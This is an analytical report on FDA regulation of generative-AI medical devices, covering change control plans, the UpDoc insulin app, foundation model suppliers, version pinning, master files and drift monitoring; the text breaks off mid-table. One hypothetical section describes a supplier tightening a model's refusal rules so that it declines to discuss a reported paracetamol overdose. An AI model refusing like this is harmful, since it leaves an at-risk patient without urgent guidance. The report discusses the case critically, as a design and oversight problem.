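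The comparison with doctors also invites a legal objection, because states license doctors, while Congress gave the FDA power over products. The more a device resembles a clinician who takes a history, reaches a diagnosis and acts on it, the easier it is to argue that an agency testing its "competence" is regulating medical practice. The best reply is that the agency would still be deciding whether a product is safe and effective for its intended use, even if the test resembles a medical exam. That reply gets weaker if the FDA moves towards supervised practice and periodic relicensing, which are closer to what the two studies it cites propose.

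### The comments on the docket

The FDA received more than 500 comments from stakeholders, whose advice varied widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) describes submissions from patients, health care providers and device companies.

Business and medical groups agree that oversight should depend on risk. The Chamber wants requirements to rise in proportion to risk, and the AMA, the largest association of American doctors, has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. This agreement doesn't settle much, since few people would defend oversight that ignores risk.

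Provider groups and the Chamber disagree more sharply about responsibility. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The Chamber wants a device's position on the grid to reflect whether a qualified person reviews its output before it reaches the patient. If the FDA accepted that, a maker could face lighter testing because a doctor will check the tool's work, and the doctor would then depend on a less thoroughly tested tool. The FDA could avoid this by giving credit for human review only when the maker has measured how many errors the reviewers catch.

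People have also disagreed, since well before the discussion paper, about how much the system needs to change. After the advisory committee's first meeting on generative AI, the device industry group AdvaMed argued that the FDA's existing tools were sufficient both before and after release, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach*. The American College of Radiology said the agency needed to update its pathways. Radiologists have worked with more AI-enabled devices than any other specialists, so their doubts deserve some weight, though they also have a professional interest in how much of their work software may take over.

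## Planned changes that need no new FDA review

A maker that passes premarket testing may sell the version it tested. Software companies tend to update their products frequently, so the FDA has to decide which later versions to review before patients use them. It can permit some changes in advance by authorising a predetermined change control plan along with the device.

### Locked, updated and adaptive models

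A locked model's weights don't change with use. Its maker can still update it by retraining or replacing it, testing the result, and releasing a new version that stays locked until the next one. An adaptive model keeps learning in use, so its answers next month depend partly on this month's patients. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that the AI devices then on the market were locked.

A language model's answers can change even when its weights are locked. The example tool could rank the same patient's diagnoses differently on two runs, and its maker could change thousands of answers by rewriting the instructions or replacing a guideline that the tool looks up. A version number for such a product is useful only if it covers the whole program.

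An adaptive version of the tool would be riskier. If it learned from the diagnoses that doctors record, and a doctor wrongly accepted its suggestion of "panic attack" for a patient with a clot in the lung, the tool would learn from its own mistake as if it were a confirmed answer. If each hospital's copy learned separately, the copies would also come to behave differently, and good results at one hospital would be weak evidence of how well the tool worked at another.

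The FDA will consider change plans that include updates software makes automatically, according to its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). It suggests that makers limit how far such updates can go, and it wants to discuss these plans with makers before they apply.

### The ordinary rule

The maker of a cleared device must file a new 510(k) before making a major change to the intended use, or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The rule for devices with premarket approval is broader, and any change that affects safety or effectiveness generally needs a supplement to the original application. The maker records smaller changes in its quality system and doesn't have to wait for the FDA.

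Even a change that improves a device can need a new application. If the maker of the example tool retrained a model to recognise more heart attacks, it would normally have to apply again because the change could significantly affect safety. The maker initially decides whether a change needs a new application. If it wrongly decides not to file one, the device is legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can seize it or go to court to stop sales.

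### The exception in section 515C

Congress added section 515C (U.S. Code § 360e–4) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022. Under this section, a device maker needs no new application for a change consistent with a plan the FDA has already approved or cleared. The section applies to devices in general and doesn't mention AI.

The FDA can clear a plan for a 510(k) device only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes and remains substantially equivalent to its predicate with them. The first condition should stop a company from selling an unfinished product on the promise of fixing it later. The FDA may require labelling, performance standards for each change, and notice if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

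Congress also requires a company that uses a changed device as a predicate to compare its product with the version the FDA originally cleared, not a later version changed under the plan. Otherwise, small unreviewed changes could accumulate from one product to the next. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that an updated version can become a predicate once the FDA has cleared it separately.

The FDA also accepts plans in De Novo requests. This matters for the example tool, which would struggle to find a predicate.

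### What goes into a plan

The FDA issued its guidance on plans for changing AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in 2025, on 18 August according to Yoo (2025) in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*. Ballard Spahr's summary of the later version describes the same main rules. The guidance is advice, but a maker that departs from a plan the FDA has authorised can be selling an illegal device.

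A predetermined change control plan has three parts. The first, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, and all of them must stay within the device's intended use. It also wants to know how often the changes will happen, whether a person or the software will make them, and whether they will reach every customer or only some. These limits apply the "focused and bounded" principle, the first of five in the FDA's 2023 *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*.

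The second part, the modification protocol, describes how the maker will carry out and check each change. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The maker has to set its pass marks in advance. If a change fails for reasons the maker can't resolve, it must record the failure and leave the change out. This follows the principle that plans should be "evidence-based", with methods for measuring benefits and risks before and after each change.

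The FDA recommends comparing each new version with the original device as well as with the previous version. Suppose a tool recognises 95% of emergencies, and its plan allows each update to lose up to one percentage point compared with the previous version. After ten updates that each met this limit, the tool could recognise only 85%. In that case, a comparison with the original would show a two-point loss at the second update.

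The third part is the impact assessment, in which the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. It corresponds to the "risk-based" principle, which also covers cumulative change. Six independent changes can produce 64 versions of a device, counting the original, so the work grows quickly as the plan gets longer, and a short list is easier to defend.

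The two remaining principles, transparency and a view of the whole life cycle, apply to all three parts. The FDA recommends that the maker use the label to state that the device has an authorised plan and, after each update, to describe what changed and how the device now performs. The maker should also have a way to track harm after an update and, where possible, return to the previous version.

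The FDA's invented examples show how literally it reads a plan:

- A hospital monitor warns staff when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker may retrain it to give fewer false alarms, as planned. When the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it starts, the maker needs a new application to claim this.
- A program for doctors analyses photographs of skin lesions. Its maker may add smartphones whose cameras meet the specifications in the plan, but not a heat-sensing camera. A version that advises patients directly needs a new application.
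- A program recommends ventilator settings. Its maker retrains it for a group of patients named in the plan, but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The change was on the list, but the maker still needs a new application.

If the FDA and the maker can't agree on a plan, the maker can withdraw it and the FDA may authorise the device without it. Changing a plan after authorisation will generally require a new application.

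### UpDoc

UpDoc is a prescription app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. It is the closest public example of a change plan for a medical product that patients talk to, although it doesn't diagnose anything. The FDA received the application (K253281) on 29 September 2025 and cleared it 85 days later, on 23 December, according to the agency's database.

A doctor sets up the treatment plan, which covers the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target, the rules for adjusting the dose, and what to do if the patient's glucose is too high or too low. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken by typing, chatting or speaking. A "Conversation Service", also called the UpDoc Agent, handles the exchange. The software uses fixed rules to compute the next dose from the doctor's settings, so the same inputs always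 give the same dose.

The company's summary, attached to the clearance letter from the FDA (2025), describes several limits on UpDoc. An adjustment can't exceed 20% in either direction unless the doctor specifies otherwise. UpDoc doesn't interpret symptoms. If a patient reports one that the doctor's plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

UpDoc's predicate was Hygieia's d-Nav System, an insulin dose calculator in which patients enter their readings on a keypad. The FDA found that the two had the same intended use. The main differences were UpDoc's voice and chat functions, symptom logging, and extra safety instructions. UpDoc avoided the shortage of predicates for conversational software by seeking clearance as a dose calculator, which a tool that generates diagnoses couldn't do.

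FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* marks both non-clinical performance and clinical studies "Not applicable", but under another heading it describes human factors studies with patients and clinicians, software testing and cybersecurity documentation. The company lists the same work as non-clinical testing. It did no clinical testing, so nobody had to show that patients using UpDoc controlled their diabetes better or had fewer episodes of dangerously low blood sugar.

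#### The changes UpDoc may make

The FDA refers to six categories of change in its summary but numbers only five, and the company also counts five:

1. Adjusting default values and clinical definitions, including the glucose goal, the number of readings in an average, the maximum dose a doctor can set, and which symptoms count as signs of low blood sugar.
2. Adding newly approved insulins and updating dose ranges to match clinical guidelines.
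3. Adding dosing features, such as carbohydrate counting and sliding scales.
4. Changing the interface, including its layout and the addition of languages such as Spanish and Mandarin.
5. Adding ways to enter data, such as Apple HealthKit, new glucose monitors and voice commands.

Before releasing any of these changes, the company must run automated tests with a 100% pass rate, and experts must review the clinical side. Every change must preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic" and leave the core clinical decisions unchanged. Data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly, with no unit conversion errors. The company must tell users about changes in the app, the doctors' portal and the labelling.

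These demands suit the dosing rules well. A programmer can check a formula against its specification and expect it to pass every time. Some changes could still do harm if they were wrong, such as a new definition of low blood sugar, but an expert can read the old and new definitions and see the whole difference.

The conversation is harder to control. A patient might say "one fifteen" and the app might record 150. If the other two readings in the average are 120 and 125, the true average is 120 mg/dL, which is within the company's example range of 80 to 130. The recorded average is about 132, which is above that range, so the rule could raise the dose even though it worked correctly. The FDA's summary contains no figure for how often such mistakes happen.

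Even if voice entry got all 1,000 test readings right, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, a patient who reported three readings a day would have about three wrong entries a year. Averaging and the 20% limit would make most of them harmless, but probably not all.

British experts raised the same concern in general terms at a February 2026 meeting on change plans for AI devices. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports that participants gave voice-to-text input and shifted decimal points as examples of interface changes that may look minor but affect safety. Two of UpDoc's five categories concern the interface and data entry. Adding Mandarin could also involve much more than translating menus if the agent will hold conversations in it, because the agent's error rate may differ between languages.

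#### Whether UpDoc counts as a generative AI device

According to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc announced on 25 June 2026 that the FDA had cleared what the company describes as the first medical software to use patient-facing language models. The FDA's decision summary does not mention a language model. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) reports that the product was entering its first deployments at major health systems.

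Three months later, MedTech Dive wrote that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, had told the publication that the FDA had not yet authorised a device that uses generative AI.

Both accounts could be true. Officials may see UpDoc's dosing rules as the device's real function and the conversation as only a way to enter data, in which case the language model isn't integral to the device. That would be a generous reading, since a misheard number can change the dose. Or officials may not have counted the product because there is no mention of language models in its public record. Innolitics describes the clearance as covering a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol, which seems fair.

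None of UpDoc's categories covers replacing its language model, so the ordinary rule would apply and the company would have to judge whether a replacement could significantly affect safety. Pointing out that the dosing rules hadn't changed wouldn't be enough without tests of the new model, as the misheard reading shows.

#### Other devices

There are few products like UpDoc so far. Besides the two chest X-ray products from Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary, MedTech Dive names a tool from Modella AI that analyses pathology images and clinical data. All three have only breakthrough designation.

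The department's statement concerned generative AI, a narrower category than foundation models. A company can adapt a general image model to output only "fracture" or "no fracture". The adapted model generates no text or images, and the FDA could clear it as an ordinary classifier, so a count of generative devices would not include it.

### A change plan for the example tool

Suppose the FDA has authorised the patients' version of the example tool for adults, and the maker wants a plan for the next two years. It might propose these changes:

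| Planned change | Limit | Test before release | Suitable for a plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer wording for an urgency level | The level itself can't change | Patients explain what they would do next | Yes |
| Blood results imported from the patient's health record | Same tests and units as typed results | Exact match with typed values | Yes |
| A new edition of a guideline the tool looks up | Named guidelines only | All stored cases, with doctors reviewing every changed answer | Probably |
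| A Spanish version | Same diagnoses and urgency levels | Cases written by Spanish speakers, with a separate limit for missed emergencies | Perhaps, after a large test |
| A new base model | Hard to state in advance | The full set of premarket tests | Doubtful |
| Use by children | Outside the intended population | None would be enough | No |

The change in the first row works well if the maker designs the tool so that the model chooses one of a few urgency levels and ordinary code displays a fixed sentence for that level. The maker can then replace "seek care within a week" with "book an appointment in the next seven days" without affecting which patients get the message. If the model writes the sentence itself, the maker would have to change the model's instructions to reword it, which could also change the diagnoses.

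Testing new wording is practical. Suppose 90% of patients understand the old sentence, and the plan allows that share to be at most five percentage points lower for the new one. If the two are equally clear, the maker would need to test each sentence on about 450 people for the new one to have an 80% chance of passing. It could recruit them in a few days.

The plan doesn't work for a new base model. Testing a small change relies on checking the part that changed and having good reason to believe that the rest didn't. Suppose 10,000 people use the tool each day, and 1,000 of them have conditions missing from the maker's test cases. The maker has every reason to expect those 1,000 people to get the same diagnoses after a change of wording, but no reason to expect this after a change of model, because the new model generates all of the tool's answers.

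The maker would also have trouble completing the protocol. The FDA asks how the maker will collect data and retrain the model, but a company that rents its model does neither. It could promise to use only models from the same supplier's product family, but a shared name doesn't limit how those models behave. It could honestly write "we will replace the model with any model that passes these tests", but people disagree about whether that is specific enough.

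### Whether a plan can be specific enough

Supporters of broad plans say a plan should specify the tests a new model must pass. They accept that nobody can list what the model will write, as long as everyone has agreed on what it must get right. Innolitics' founder told the FDA's advisers in 2024 that a change plan is "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved".

Existing practice gives this view some support. The FDA allows makers to plan for retraining a scan classifier, even though nobody can list every answer the retrained classifier will give either. Its guidance also covers changes to a neural network's architecture, if the maker justifies them, and says that more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of changes. According to Innolitics, the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper suggests that a maker could test a modified device against the same capabilities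 as the original, and that a change plan is one way to arrange this. Lenz also thinks that plans could help with generative AI, but adds that the quality system rules may need updating. *Total product lifecycle regulatory considerations and recommendations for generative AI-enabled medical devices* (2026) favours adapting the life cycle approach, including its change controls, over abandoning it.

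Sceptics can cite the FDA's own discussion paper, in which, RAPS reports, the agency wrote that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical". If tests can't cover the first model's behaviour, they can't cover its replacement's either. The FDA addresses this for the first model by adding clinical confirmation, but a plan that relied on benchmarks alone would let the replacement skip that stage.

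Pre-approved tests also get weaker each time the maker uses them. A tool that misses 1% of emergencies has about a 5% chance of handling 300 emergency cases without a miss, but if the maker tries ten such models, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A plan for replacing the model should therefore limit the number of attempts or require new cases for each one.

Replacing a rented model under such a plan also raises a legal difficulty, because the FDA has to be satisfied about every change in the plan when it authorises the device, and the replacement model may not exist yet. A retrained classifier doesn't exist at that point either, but the FDA can examine the maker's data and training methods as well as its tests, whereas with a rented model it would have only the tests.

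Participants in the MHRA's workshop, which also examined a language model that summarises patient records, were cautious. They thought that a plan shouldn't include changes nobody can adequately monitor, and that many minor updates could add up to a new product, though they couldn't say at what point. They were also unsure how to handle changes to an underlying model that the device's maker can't see. Their views aren't the regulator's policy, and change plans don't yet have a formal place in British device law.

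Whether the FDA should agree in advance to a new base model probably depends on how much of the device's output the model controls. In a product like UpDoc, the model passes a few facts, such as a number, a meal or a symptom, to fixed rules. A maker can test that step thoroughly with each new model, so a specific plan for replacing the model seems possible. In the example tool, the model produces the diagnosis itself, and no fixed rule can stop a new mistake from reaching the patient. The FDA shouldn't agree in advance to a new base model for such a tool, at least until several reviewed replacements have shown that good test results reliably predict good results with patients.

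The FDA could review each new model without requiring a full new application. The law firm Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is considering a range of approaches to changes in generative AI devices, from a record in the maker's own files to authorisation before each change. As a middle option, the FDA could agree on the tests in the original plan, then do a short review of the maker's results for each new model before the maker switches to it. Some workshop participants also favoured targeted reviews of this kind. The maker would need to keep the old model running until the FDA had finished, which it may not be able to do if it rents the model.

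## Responsibility when another company supplies the model

If the maker of the example tool rents its model from another company, it may not control when the model changes. Arnold & Porter lists three ways a generative AI device can change after release: the maker updates or retrains it, the model itself keeps evolving, or an outside developer updates the underlying model. In the last case, the outside developer may have no duty to the FDA, and the maker, which does, may not know that the model has changed.

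### The four parties and the legal manufacturer

Up to four organisations can affect an answer from the example tool. The device maker designs and sells the product and writes the model's instructions. The foundation model developer trains the model and decides which requests it should refuse. A cloud host, which may be the developer, runs the model on its servers. A hospital that buys the doctors' version connects it to patient records and may choose some settings, such as which local guidelines the tool looks up.

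The FDA's quality system regulation defines a manufacturer as anyone who designs, assembles or processes a finished device. When a diagnostic tool uses another company's language model, the manufacturer is therefore the company that makes the tool. The regulation doesn't apply to companies that only make components, though the FDA encourages them to follow it. A developer that rents out a general-purpose model has even less connection to device law than a company that makes pacemaker batteries. If the developer sold its own diagnostic product, it would be that product's manufacturer.

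A hospital could also take on a manufacturer's duties if it significantly changed the tool's safety, performance or intended use. Choosing from the settings the maker offers shouldn't count, but rewriting the instructions so that a tool for adults accepts child patients probably would.

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper keeps this division. Innolitics quotes the agency as saying that the evaluation should be of the device as people will use it, "not the foundation model standing alone". Covington adds that the device maker must do the evaluation. The main reason is that one model can behave very differently in two products, so testing the model alone can't show what a patient will see. Suppose two companies rent the same model, and one instructs it to list the most likely causes first while the other instructs it to list the most dangerous first. For a young man with a sore chest, the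 first tool might start with muscle strain and the second with a blood clot in the lung.

This arrangement is weak because it makes the maker responsible for things it can't inspect. Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, notes that this can make it hard for makers to ensure quality and safety. According to Hall Render, the model may also influence refusals, content policies, output format and version control. The maker can test for all of these but doesn't decide them.

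### Disputes over who should answer for the tool

RAPS reports that the FDA's outside advisers debated whether the manufacturers of generative AI devices or the health systems that deploy them should be accountable, and that some questioned whether the FDA should be involved at all. One speaker, Peter Elkin of the University at Buffalo, thought local governance was probably more important than national governance because values are often local.

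Local control makes sense for settings and workflow, but hospitals are poorly placed to detect changes in a model that another company supplies. Each hospital would have to look for the same change separately, with fewer cases than the maker has.

The provider groups in Vaidya's report want technology companies to be responsible. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ATA Action, which lobbies for telehealth, also called for manufacturer accountability. But two technology companies are involved here, the device maker, which is best equipped to evaluate the finished tool, and the model's developer, which is best equipped to know that the model has changed. Kellie Owens, the medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should be responsible for making sure their products keep working well, but that in her experience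 "that's not always happening". She expects hospitals to vet the tools and use them responsibly.

Foundation model providers, device makers and health systems contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's letter. The Chamber's request for tests based on a device's intended use is sensible, but it also suits the model providers because it keeps the FDA's attention on the finished device.

A fair division would make each party responsible for what it controls. The device maker would be responsible for the finished device, the hospital for its own settings, and the model developer for warning device makers about changes and keeping old versions available for an agreed time. Device law already covers the device maker, but the developer's responsibilities depend almost entirely on its contract.

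### A change without notice

Suppose the FDA has authorised both versions of the example tool. The model's developer then decides that its models discuss drug overdoses too freely, and tightens their refusal rules. It keeps the model's name and version number the same and doesn't tell its customers about the change.

That afternoon a woman tells the patients' version of the tool that she took a lot of paracetamol last night and feels fine. On Monday it would have sent her to hospital immediately, since a paracetamol overdose can destroy the liver in someone who feels well at first. Now the model politely declines to discuss it, and its reply lacks the urgency level that the rest of the program requires.

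The maker's own code determines what she sees next. If the program treats a missing urgency level as "routine", she may stay at home. If it shows a fixed message telling her to call poison control or an ambulance, the refusal does little harm. The maker can write that message before release without knowing anything about the developer's plans.

The parties have very different chances of noticing the problem:

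| Party | What it can notice | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | That it changed the rules, but not how the tool handles a refusal | Whatever its contract requires |
| Cloud host | A new version, if it installs one | Whatever its contract requires |
| Device maker | More refusals and missing urgency levels, if it checks for them | Investigate, protect patients and correct the device |
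| Hospital | Strange answers in a few cases | Report deaths and serious injuries linked to the device |
| Patient | One answer, with nothing to compare it with | Nothing |

Once the maker notices, it should first protect the people using the tool that day. It could switch to a backup model it has already tested, or show the fixed message whenever someone mentions an overdose. It should then rerun its stored cases, because the new rules may also have affected answers to questions about insulin, sleeping pills or alcohol.

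The international standard ISO 13485, now part of the FDA's regulation, requires a maker that learns of a change in a purchased product to determine whether the change affects the device. The maker also has to consider whether the changed device needs a new FDA application. The rule for cleared devices covers a product that is "about to be" significantly changed in design or components. That wording fits a maker that knows about a change in advance, but in the example, the maker may have been selling a significantly changed device since noon without knowing it.

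If the maker corrects the tool to reduce a risk to health, it will generally have to report the correction to the FDA. It should also warn users who received a refusal, if it can reach them. Device law doesn't require the model's developer to do either, even though the developer caused the problem.

Lenz points out a related gap in the quality system rules. A design change triggers new testing after release, but a generative AI device may change continuously or drift without any discrete change to trigger that testing. If the supplier updates the model without notice, the update looks like drift to the device maker.

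### Fixed versions

In the discussion paper, the FDA asks how makers can detect and respond to a supplier's updates, including through contracts and technical controls. A common technical control is "version pinning", in which the supplier agrees to keep serving one dated version of the model instead of moving the maker to the newest. Pinning should prevent the most obvious problem, where the supplier suddenly replaces the model that passed the maker's tests.

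The system around a pinned model may still change. For example, a developer may run a separate filter that blocks some questions before the model receives them, and could change that filter without touching the weights. The contract therefore needs to require that the filters, hidden instructions and settings stay the same, as well as the weights. Otherwise, the paracetamol case could happen even with a pinned model.

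Pinning also lasts only until the supplier retires the version. A supplier that charges by use has little reason to maintain an old model for a few device makers, and the longer a maker stays on it, the more improvements and security fixes it misses. If the developer releases the model's weights, the maker can run its own copy indefinitely, and nobody else can change it. But the maker then has to do the cloud host's work, and it still doesn't know what was in the training data.

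### Notice clauses

ISO 13485 calls for a written agreement, where applicable, that the supplier will notify the buyer before making changes that affect whether its product meets the buyer's requirements. This helps only if the buyer's written requirements cover the relevant behaviour. If the contract requires only a "general-purpose text model", the model developer could completely change the refusal rules and still meet that requirement. The device maker should include refusals in the contract's requirements and, ideally, give the developer some test cases.

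The length of notice also matters, because a replacement model may need a new clearance. The FDA took 85 days to clear UpDoc, the insulin app. If the developer gave 60 days' notice before withdrawing a version, a review of that length would end 25 days after the old model had gone, even if the maker applied on the first day of notice, before testing the replacement. A realistic clause would require the developer to give several months' notice or keep the old version running until the review ends.

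Hall Render advises companies to check their contracts for update notices, audit rights, service commitments, incident response and contingency plans. The maker of the example tool should also check that its supplier's terms allow diagnostic use. Otherwise, it could win FDA authorisation for a product that the supplier is entitled to switch off. Small makers may have trouble negotiating these terms with a large AI developer, and compensation for a breach would not undo harm already done to a patient.

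### Nightly test runs

A maker can also check for changes itself by running the same test cases every night. In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether this was enough to detect when a cloud supplier changes a model unexpectedly. The agency is now asking the public about the wider problem of supplier changes in Question 24 of the discussion paper.

Nightly tests work well for detecting large changes. Suppose the new refusal rules affect 4% of emergencies. About 12 of the 300 emergency cases in the nightly test would start to fail, and the maker would know by Wednesday morning. But if the tool handles 500 emergencies a day, spread evenly, it would refuse about ten people between noon and midnight. A smaller hourly test would catch the change sooner.

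Rare failures are much harder to catch. If the change affects one emergency in 1,000, the 300 test cases will probably include none that it affects. Repeating the same cases every night for a month barely helps, because those the new rules don't affect will keep passing. If the maker instead tests 300 new cases each night, the chance of including at least one affected case reaches 95% after ten nights. The maker should therefore keep some cases fixed for comparison and replace the rest regularly.

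A language model's answers vary, so a few test cases may fail on a night when nothing has changed. The maker needs to know how many usually fail before it can recognise an unusual number. It also has to send the tests through the same route as patients' questions, because a supplier may at first apply a change to only some of its traffic. The maker can tell from failed tests that something has changed but not what, so it may still need the developer's help.

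### Foundation Model Device Master Files

The FDA also suggests dealing with the missing information through its existing Device Master File programme, which lets a supplier send confidential information directly to the agency and lets device makers refer to it in their applications. In an interview with MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the idea to an arrangement for drugs. A company that makes gel capsules may not want to reveal their ingredients to a drug company, but the FDA needs to know them when it assesses a drug in those capsules.

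For a language model, the process would work like this:

1. The model's developer, or a platform that hosts the model, voluntarily submits a file to the FDA.
2. The tool's maker asks for permission to refer to the file, and the developer grants it.
3. The maker cites the file in its application and includes its own tests of the finished tool.
4. The FDA's reviewers read the two together.

According to Hall Render, the file could contain the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, supported uses, known limitations and health-related failures. It could also cover benchmark results, performance across patient groups, guardrails, promises about updates, and whether audit logs are available.

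For the example tool, a reviewer would probably learn little about missed heart attacks from the model's architecture. The origin of the training data would be more useful, because it could show whether the model had been trained on the maker's test cases. A log could help investigators establish which version answered a patient who was later harmed. If the developer knew that its model often confused units of measurement, the FDA could ask the maker to test for that error.

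A developer can submit one file for many customers, which saves duplicate work and lets the FDA judge their products more consistently. Innolitics writes that the FDA had suggested the master file programme for a model inside another company's device before the discussion paper, in the minutes of a 2024 meeting about an Innolitics project.

Companies have considered the same approach for AI models used to develop drugs. Covington's *Could FDA Model Master Files Facilitate Use of Third-Party AI Models* (2025) describes a type of drug master file that involves a letter of intent. Under draft FDA guidance, the company should explain in the letter what the file will contain and why the information is too confidential for an ordinary application. Covington also warns that some information about such files is public.

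A master file would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and the device maker would still have to prove that its product is safe and effective, because the FDA focuses on the finished device. The same model could be used in one tool that explains rashes and another that spots strokes, and a file about the model can't establish that either tool works. Advertising an "FDA-filed model" would therefore give buyers almost no information about the product's safety.

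### The limited incentive to disclose

In Question 25, the FDA concedes the plan's biggest problem, developers' "limited incentive to disclose," and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. The device maker gets most of the benefit, while the developer does the work and takes the risk. Competitors could benefit from a detailed account of the training data if it leaked. A list of known medical failures could be used as evidence in a lawsuit. A promise to keep old versions running would cost money, and the developer would have to revise the file with each new model.

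Innolitics is more optimistic. It thinks good documentation could set a model developer apart from its rivals, because device companies using the model would find it easier to get their products cleared. That may persuade developers that want to sell to device companies, but medical devices are probably a small market for the largest developers. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, thinks the FDA may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates".

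The FDA could offer lighter premarket testing to device makers whose supplier has filed. That would strongly encourage filing, but it would be a mistake because the file contains little evidence about the finished tool. Faster answers to reviewers' questions would be a safer reward. Congress could instead require any developer that knowingly supplies a device maker to file, though some developers might then refuse medical customers. The industry would probably resist as well. CTA, a technology trade association, has urged the FDA to first check whether existing oversight covers generative AI devices and to avoid overly restrictive requirements.

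The most useful items in the file may not need to be secret. A promise of six months' notice reveals nothing about how a model works, so a developer could put it in a public policy or an ordinary contract. Published documentation can also go directly into an application. An example submission in Innolitics' *FDA Strategy for Foundation Models, Gen AI, LLMs, AI Scribes, and Beyond* describes the foundation model's training and lists data cards, which are short summaries of datasets.

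### Whether a confidential file counts as transparency

A file that only the FDA can read doesn't meet the regulators' definition of transparency, because doctors and patients learn nothing from it. The tool's maker would remain responsible for the product but couldn't read the file unless the model's developer chose to share it.

Confidential disclosure could still help users indirectly. If a developer's file showed that the model performs worse when people describe symptoms in nonstandard English, the FDA could ask the tool's maker to test the finished tool with such users and report the results on its label. Those results would be more useful to doctors than the original file, and the developer's secrets would stay protected.

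This depends on a reviewer noticing the problem and being free to act on it. With existing master files, the FDA generally sends questions about confidential contents to the company that owns the file, so the maker might learn only that the reviewers have a concern. The maker would then find it hard to design the right test.

Developers have good reason to keep a model's architecture and training data details confidential, but much less reason to withhold known medical failures. If a developer has found that its model confuses milligrams with micrograms, every company building a medical product on that model needs to know, including those whose products fall outside the FDA's authority. The FDA could require any developer that submits a confidential file to also publish a short list of the model's health-related failures and the developer's policy on updates. This requirement might discourage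 some developers from filing, but those that agreed would give doctors and device makers useful information.

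## Monitoring after release

The example tool can get worse after release even if the supplier never changes the model, because its users and medical practice change. Monitoring means regularly checking how a device performs in use, whether or not anyone has complained. The 2021 principles only require that a device can be monitored, so a maker could meet them by storing every conversation without reading any.

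### What adverse event reports miss

A maker must tell the FDA when it learns that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one if it happened again. The FDA collects these reports in a database called MAUDE. The system depends on somebody noticing the harm, connecting it to the device, and telling the maker or a hospital.

This works fairly well for a pacemaker with a dead battery, but badly for advice. If a man reads in the patients' version of the example tool that his chest pain is muscle strain, and he then dies at home, his family may never learn that he used the tool.

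Suppose the tool handles 10,000 conversations a day, one in 50 involves an emergency, and it misses 2% of those emergencies. It then misses four a day, or about 1,460 a year. If one miss in 100 leads to a report, the maker receives about 15 reports a year. Doubling the miss rate would raise that to about 29, or only two or three a month. The number of reports would also double if the tool had twice as many users and the same miss rate.

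Of 691 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had cleared, only 36 had any adverse event reports, and one of those reports was of a death. The low number may mean that the devices are safe or that nobody traced their errors, and we can't tell which from the reports alone. If the doctors' version of the tool falls outside the definition of a device, its maker doesn't have to report adverse events.

### Performance drift

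Performance drift is a change in how well a device works after release. According to Digital Health Insights, the FDA attributes it to changes in patient populations, data environments or underlying model components. Model components can change when a supplier updates them, but changes in patients or data can cause drift even if nobody has altered the program.

Imagine that the tool misses 1% of emergencies in people under 75 and 6% in people over 75. At launch, older people account for 20% of the emergencies. Then a charity recommends the tool to pensioners, and their share rises to 60%:

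- At launch: 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 6% = 2%
- Afterwards: 0.40 × 1% + 0.60 × 6% = 4%

The overall miss rate has doubled, although the tool is no worse for any individual patient. The tool was always less accurate for some age groups, and a label with results by age would have shown this.

Medicine can also change after the tool is released. A new virus might make a familiar set of symptoms dangerous, or a laboratory might start reporting a blood test in different units. An answer that used to be correct for a given input would then be wrong.

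### The 2025 request for comment

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* reports that the request covered ways to detect drift in inputs and outputs. According to Mondaq's *FDA Continues Focus on AI Fronts*, the agency observed that makers evaluate many of these devices mainly through retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks.

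The FDA also asked what data to use, when human experts should review results, what should trigger a closer look, and how people use the software, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. The last question matters for the doctors' version of the example tool. If doctors accepted 80% of its suggestions last year and accept 97% now, either the tool has improved or the doctors have stopped checking, and the maker would need to find out which.

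Some of the FDA's questions about monitoring are easier to answer for software that reads scans than for software that converses with users. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a hypothetical company that uses hospital records to track its imaging tool's sensitivity and false positives, with automatic alerts for drift and periodic review by radiologists. The maker of a diagnostic language model that patients use themselves may not know whether a user went to hospital, let alone which one.

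### Three ways to monitor a generative AI device

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA describes three methods. The table applies them to the patients' version.

| Method | What happens | A change it should catch | A change it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
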